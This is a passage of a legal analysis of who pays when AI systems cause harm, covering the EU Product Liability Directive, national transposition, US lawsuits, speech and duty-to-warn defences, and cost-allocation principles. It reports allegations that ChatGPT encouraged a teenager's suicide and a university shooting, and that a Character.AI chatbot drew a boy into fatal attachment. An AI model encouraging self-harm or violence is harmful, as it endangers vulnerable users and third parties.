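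Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. The law usually limits this to defective products and unusually dangerous activities, and in a product case the injured person still has to prove the defect. Strict liability matters most for tools that nobody can make completely safe. Suppose an agent seriously harms someone once in every million tasks even though its provider took every reasonable precaution. Over 100 million tasks, it would harm about 100 people, none of whom could win a negligence claim against the provider. For this reason, Hawthorne questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents that harm third parties.

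### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen strict liability for defective software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 law written with physical goods in mind. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Services launched before that date stay under the old law, probably until an update changes them substantially.

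A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and whether the product can keep learning after release. A talking bear for three-year-olds therefore has to meet a higher standard than an AI office assistant.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for some kinds of harm. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves. The directive would help the injured pupil, but a patient whose letter leaked or an applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected would need another law, such as the GDPR. In 2025 the European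 Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot's wrong answer counts as a defect. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) state that information is not a product and exclude the content of e-books and media files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old law, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI provider could compare its chatbot's answer with that tip, but the comparison is weak because a newspaper doesn't compose new instructions for each reader, and the recitals recognise that people expect algorithms to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A court will still have to settle the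 question.

The new law matters most for what happens after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update, as long as the product is still within its control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has that control. A hosted model therefore stays under its provider's control while the service runs, and a provider that ignores a dangerous fault can't escape liability by showing that the model was safe at launch.

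The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable for the owner's failure to install one. This should help a publisher of open weights that has released a corrected version but can't install it for users.

| Party | Position under the directive | Main way to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Liable if its model is a defective component that makes the app defective | Prove that the app's design, or the app company's instructions, caused the defect |
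| App company | Liable for the whole app, including a defective model it built in | Prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, where national law allows this defence |
| Company that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement, then supplies it | Liable as a manufacturer | Prove that the defect lies in a part it did not change |
| Publisher of open-source software outside commercial activity | Not covered | Keep the release non-commercial |
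| School that only uses the app | Usually not covered | Take reasonable care, because national negligence law still applies |

If the model and the app are both defective, the parents can claim the full amount from either company. The company that pays can seek a share from the other under national law. Neither can limit its liability to the parents by contract. That rule protects only the injured person, so a cap on damages in the provider's business terms might still stop the app company from recovering most of what it paid.

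The directive lets small software suppliers negotiate with the manufacturers that use their components for protection against such claims. In AI, the small company is often the buyer of the component, and it gets no matching protection.

The open-source exception covers only non-commercial releases, such as a research model that a university publishes and earns nothing from. If the homework company builds that model into its app, the company alone is liable for the model's defects. But giving software away can still be commercial, so a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may not qualify. The European Union's recitals also describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run, change and share the software, which a licence that prohibits some uses arguably doesn't. A publisher could therefore lose the exception by forbidding abusive uses.

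### Easier proof

The parents still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but once they have made their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned.

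If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury. They don't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about safety rules will be less useful at first, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Disclosure also depends on what the company has kept. If the provider stored nothing under a zero-retention agreement and the app company kept no log, the family may have only the pupil's own copy of the conversation. Zero retention best protects a user's privacy, but it can make it harder for that user to get compensation.

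### Adoption by the member states

A directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, out of 27 countries, had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update. Twelve had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The other five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress.

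Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, has since scheduled a vote on product liability reform for 8 October, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the Bundestag had passed the law that week. The new rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Austria, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

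If a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and an injured person may be able to sue the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Finland won't let manufacturers argue that science could not have revealed the defect, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make the presumption for technically difficult cases easier to trigger. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Guidance would help companies and also claimants, who would otherwise have to pay for the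 first test cases.

### Three American lawsuits

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, so injured people rely mainly on state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son took his own life. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the underlying model. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including one that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims and no appeals court reviewed the judge's ruling.

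In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was still pending at the start of 2026.

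The third lawsuit concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. The woman who sued alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

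### Broken terms and defeated safeguards

OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on its terms of use, which barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. Such terms may help a company against an adult who accepted them. They help much less against a child, and hardly at all against people who never agreed to them, such as those shown in Grok's images.

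Under product law, liability also depends on whether the company could have foreseen the misuse. A company that admits 13-year-olds with a parent's permission can foresee that some will sign up without it.

The defence is stronger when the safeguard is harder to defeat. If an expert spends ten hours breaking a well-tested safeguard and is harmed by the result, a court could reasonably blame the expert. It should be much less willing to excuse a provider whose safeguard a distressed teenager can get past in a few minutes. The EU's directive similarly treats some misuse as foreseeable, especially by children, and doesn't accept a warning as a fix for a defect. An injured person's own fault can reduce their compensation, but the manufacturer doesn't owe them less because a stranger exploited a weakness in the product.

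### Output as speech

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge was not prepared to accept that argument at an early stage of the case, and allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed.

The speech defence has some basis in older cases. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court held that product liability didn't extend to the ideas in a book. If AI companies had to pay for every mistaken statement, they would withhold a lot of useful information. But many of the demands in these lawsuits, such as checking ages or interrupting a conversation about suicide, concern how the service works, and a company can meet most of them without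 suppressing anyone's opinions.

AI providers might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that Google's AI summaries differ from ordinary search results because the AI rewrites other people's words, much as a journalist would. A company would also struggle to claim a chatbot's answer as its own protected speech while arguing that someone else supplied it.

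### No duty to warn

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. In 1976, for example, California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect the person a patient threatens. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot provider has a comparable relationship with its users.

OpenAI's defence in the Florida case is strong if its systems never flagged the gunman. It would be weaker in a case where staff had reviewed an alarming account, as OpenAI's staff had before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. This gives providers a perverse incentive to monitor less, because they may owe less if they know less. Courts could instead ask what a reasonable provider would have detected, but that would push companies to examine more private conversations. The defence also doesn't apply to a claim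 about design, which depends on what ChatGPT told the gunman, not on whether OpenAI called the police.

### Blaming the AI

Some companies have tried to avoid liability for their own tools. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal sided with the customer.

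California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another company was at fault, so a provider and a deployer can still blame each other.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". That description is fair, since Google builds the model, generates the summary and publishes it on its own page. The ruling is a weaker guide to cases where one company supplies the model and another publishes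 the answer.

Schneier warns that if the ruling holds, it could be devastating for the feature. He calculates that an error rate of about 10% would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That assumes every Google search produces a summary, so the figure is probably too high. He also accepts that most of the errors are harmless. Google could considerably reduce its legal risk by being more careful with summaries about named people. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

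Congress has not decided where liability should fall. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product-liability claims against developers, and against deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish specified information about their models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

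### Principles for placing the cost

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He applies these principles to compliance with the AI Act, but they are also useful for deciding who should pay for an injury.

In the case of the chemistry experiment, the four principles support different answers about who should be liable. The provider controls the model, but the app company controls the product and could more easily foresee that children would try the experiment at home. Both benefit from the sale, while the provider probably has more money and expertise. Benefit is the least helpful of the four principles, because nearly everyone in the chain earns something, and a company's profit doesn't show that it could have prevented the accident.

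According to Teichmann, the AI Act imposes lighter duties for open models because their publishers no longer control how people use them. But the publishers chose to give up that control. If doing so always ended their liability, a company with a risky model would have a reason to publish the weights instead of hosting the model safely.

Product law has long distinguished raw materials from components. A steelmaker isn't normally liable for a badly designed bridge, but a company that makes faulty brakes is liable for the car crash they cause. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* summarises a discussion in Singapore about whether an AI model is more like the steel or the brakes. A developer's liability should be greater if its design choices strongly affect the final product and only it knows the model's flaws. By that test, a modern general-purpose model is closer to the brakes, because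 its provider has trained it to refuse some requests and follow others, and customers can't inspect a hosted model themselves.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of harm should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a fault in a model will cause €6 million of harm, spread evenly among the customers of 500 deployers. The provider can fix it once for €2 million. Each deployer can fix it in its own product for €20,000, for a total of €10 million.

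| Who makes the fix | Cost | Harm avoided | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | €2 million | €6 million | €4 million gain |
| All 500 deployers | €10 million | €6 million | €4 million loss |

If only the deployers are liable, each would have to spend €20,000 on a repair to prevent €12,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, each will pay the compensation and leave the fault in place. Under the negligence formula, leaving the fault isn't careless, because the repair costs more than the expected harm, so the victims get nothing. The deployers could jointly pay the provider to fix the model, at €4,000 each, but each would prefer the others to pay. If the provider is liable, it will fix the model, because the €2 million repair costs less than the €6 million it would expect to pay in compensation.

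Who should be liable can depend on what the provider knows. Suppose the deployers are clinics, and the fault appears only with a kind of dosage chart that the provider has never seen. The provider would have to spend €7 million studying its customers' work to find the fault, and another €2 million to fix it. The €9 million total is more than the cost of the harm, so a liable provider would compensate patients rather than prevent the harm. Repairs by the clinics would still cost €10 million.

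The cheapest solution is for one clinic to report the fault, which might cost it €5,000, and for the provider to make the €2 million repair. The law should therefore make a clinic liable if it knew of the danger and didn't report it, and the provider liable if it ignored the report. But if all the harm occurred at 50 of the clinics, those clinics could repair their own systems for €1 million. They would then be the ones who could prevent the harm most cheaply, as well as the ones who knew of the danger.

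Courts rarely have such figures, and they see them only after the harm has occurred. The principle works better when applied separately to each kind of fault than when used to make one party in the chain pay for everything.

### Upstream, downstream or both

The case for holding AI providers liable is that only they can make some repairs, such as retraining a model that gives dangerous medical advice. But a provider that pays for its customers' mistakes will want to monitor those customers more closely and keep more records, which many banks and hospitals are trying to avoid.

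Schneier supports downstream liability, arguing that a company should answer for an AI agent as it would for a human employee, because otherwise it could escape liability by replacing staff with software. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, would leave the final decision on an agent's actions with the organisation that bears the consequences, because a provider may know the model best but not the customer's contracts, approval rules or local law. The proposed solution builds on a system from Wang's earlier work. The paper concerns authority, not compensation, but an organisation that insists on making the final decision has a weak claim that somebody else should pay for it.

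Safety rules that apply only to deployers can make AI products less safe. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model that one researcher built with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. In the model, a developer and an application company each choose how much to invest in safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both. If the regulator sets a weak minimum for the application company alone, the developer may cut its own safety investment by more than the application company adds, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. Well-chosen requirements for both companies can improve safety and, in some settings, leave both better off.

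The result is theoretical and concerns minimum standards, so it can't show how real providers would respond if courts changed who pays for harm. It is still a good reason to doubt that making deployers responsible will leave providers' efforts unchanged.

Under joint liability, no one has to choose a single responsible company before the victim is paid. This matters most when a small deployer can't pay. Suppose a court awards €1 million to an injured user and assigns 80% of the fault to an app company with €50,000 in assets and 20% to the model provider. If each company owes only its own share, as Florida law generally provides, the user gets €200,000 from the provider and €50,000 from the app company. Under joint liability, the user gets the full €1 million, and the provider pays €950,000 of it.

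That is hard on a provider that was mostly careful, but the alternative leaves the loss with someone who had no part in the failure. Unlike the user, the provider can also protect itself by asking what a customer is building, charging more for risky products or requiring insurance. Most of the large providers that PIRG tested asked new developers almost nothing, so more caution would be welcome. But providers might refuse small customers instead, which would protect large companies from competition.

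Compulsory insurance for deployers in risky fields would reduce that danger, because victims and providers could both collect from an insurer. Norhashim notes that insurance works best when there is good information about the risk, and that being insured may make companies less careful. Insurers can limit this carelessness by charging more after a claim, but getting good information is harder while deployers don't disclose their incidents.

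Open release is the hardest case for joint liability. A publisher can't vet the people who download a model or charge them according to risk. Few companies would publish capable models if they had to pay for whatever strangers did with altered copies, and the public would lose most of the benefits of open release. But if publishers never had to pay, victims would often be left with only a claim against an anonymous modifier.

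A sensible compromise is to judge the publisher by what it could have done before release. It should be liable if it skipped tests that comparable companies run or left out a safeguard that would have lasted, but not for a danger that someone else added later with substantial new training. Refusal training alone would rarely be enough for the most serious dangers, because publishers already know how cheaply others can remove it. For those dangers, the court would have to ask whether a careful company would have published the weights at all.
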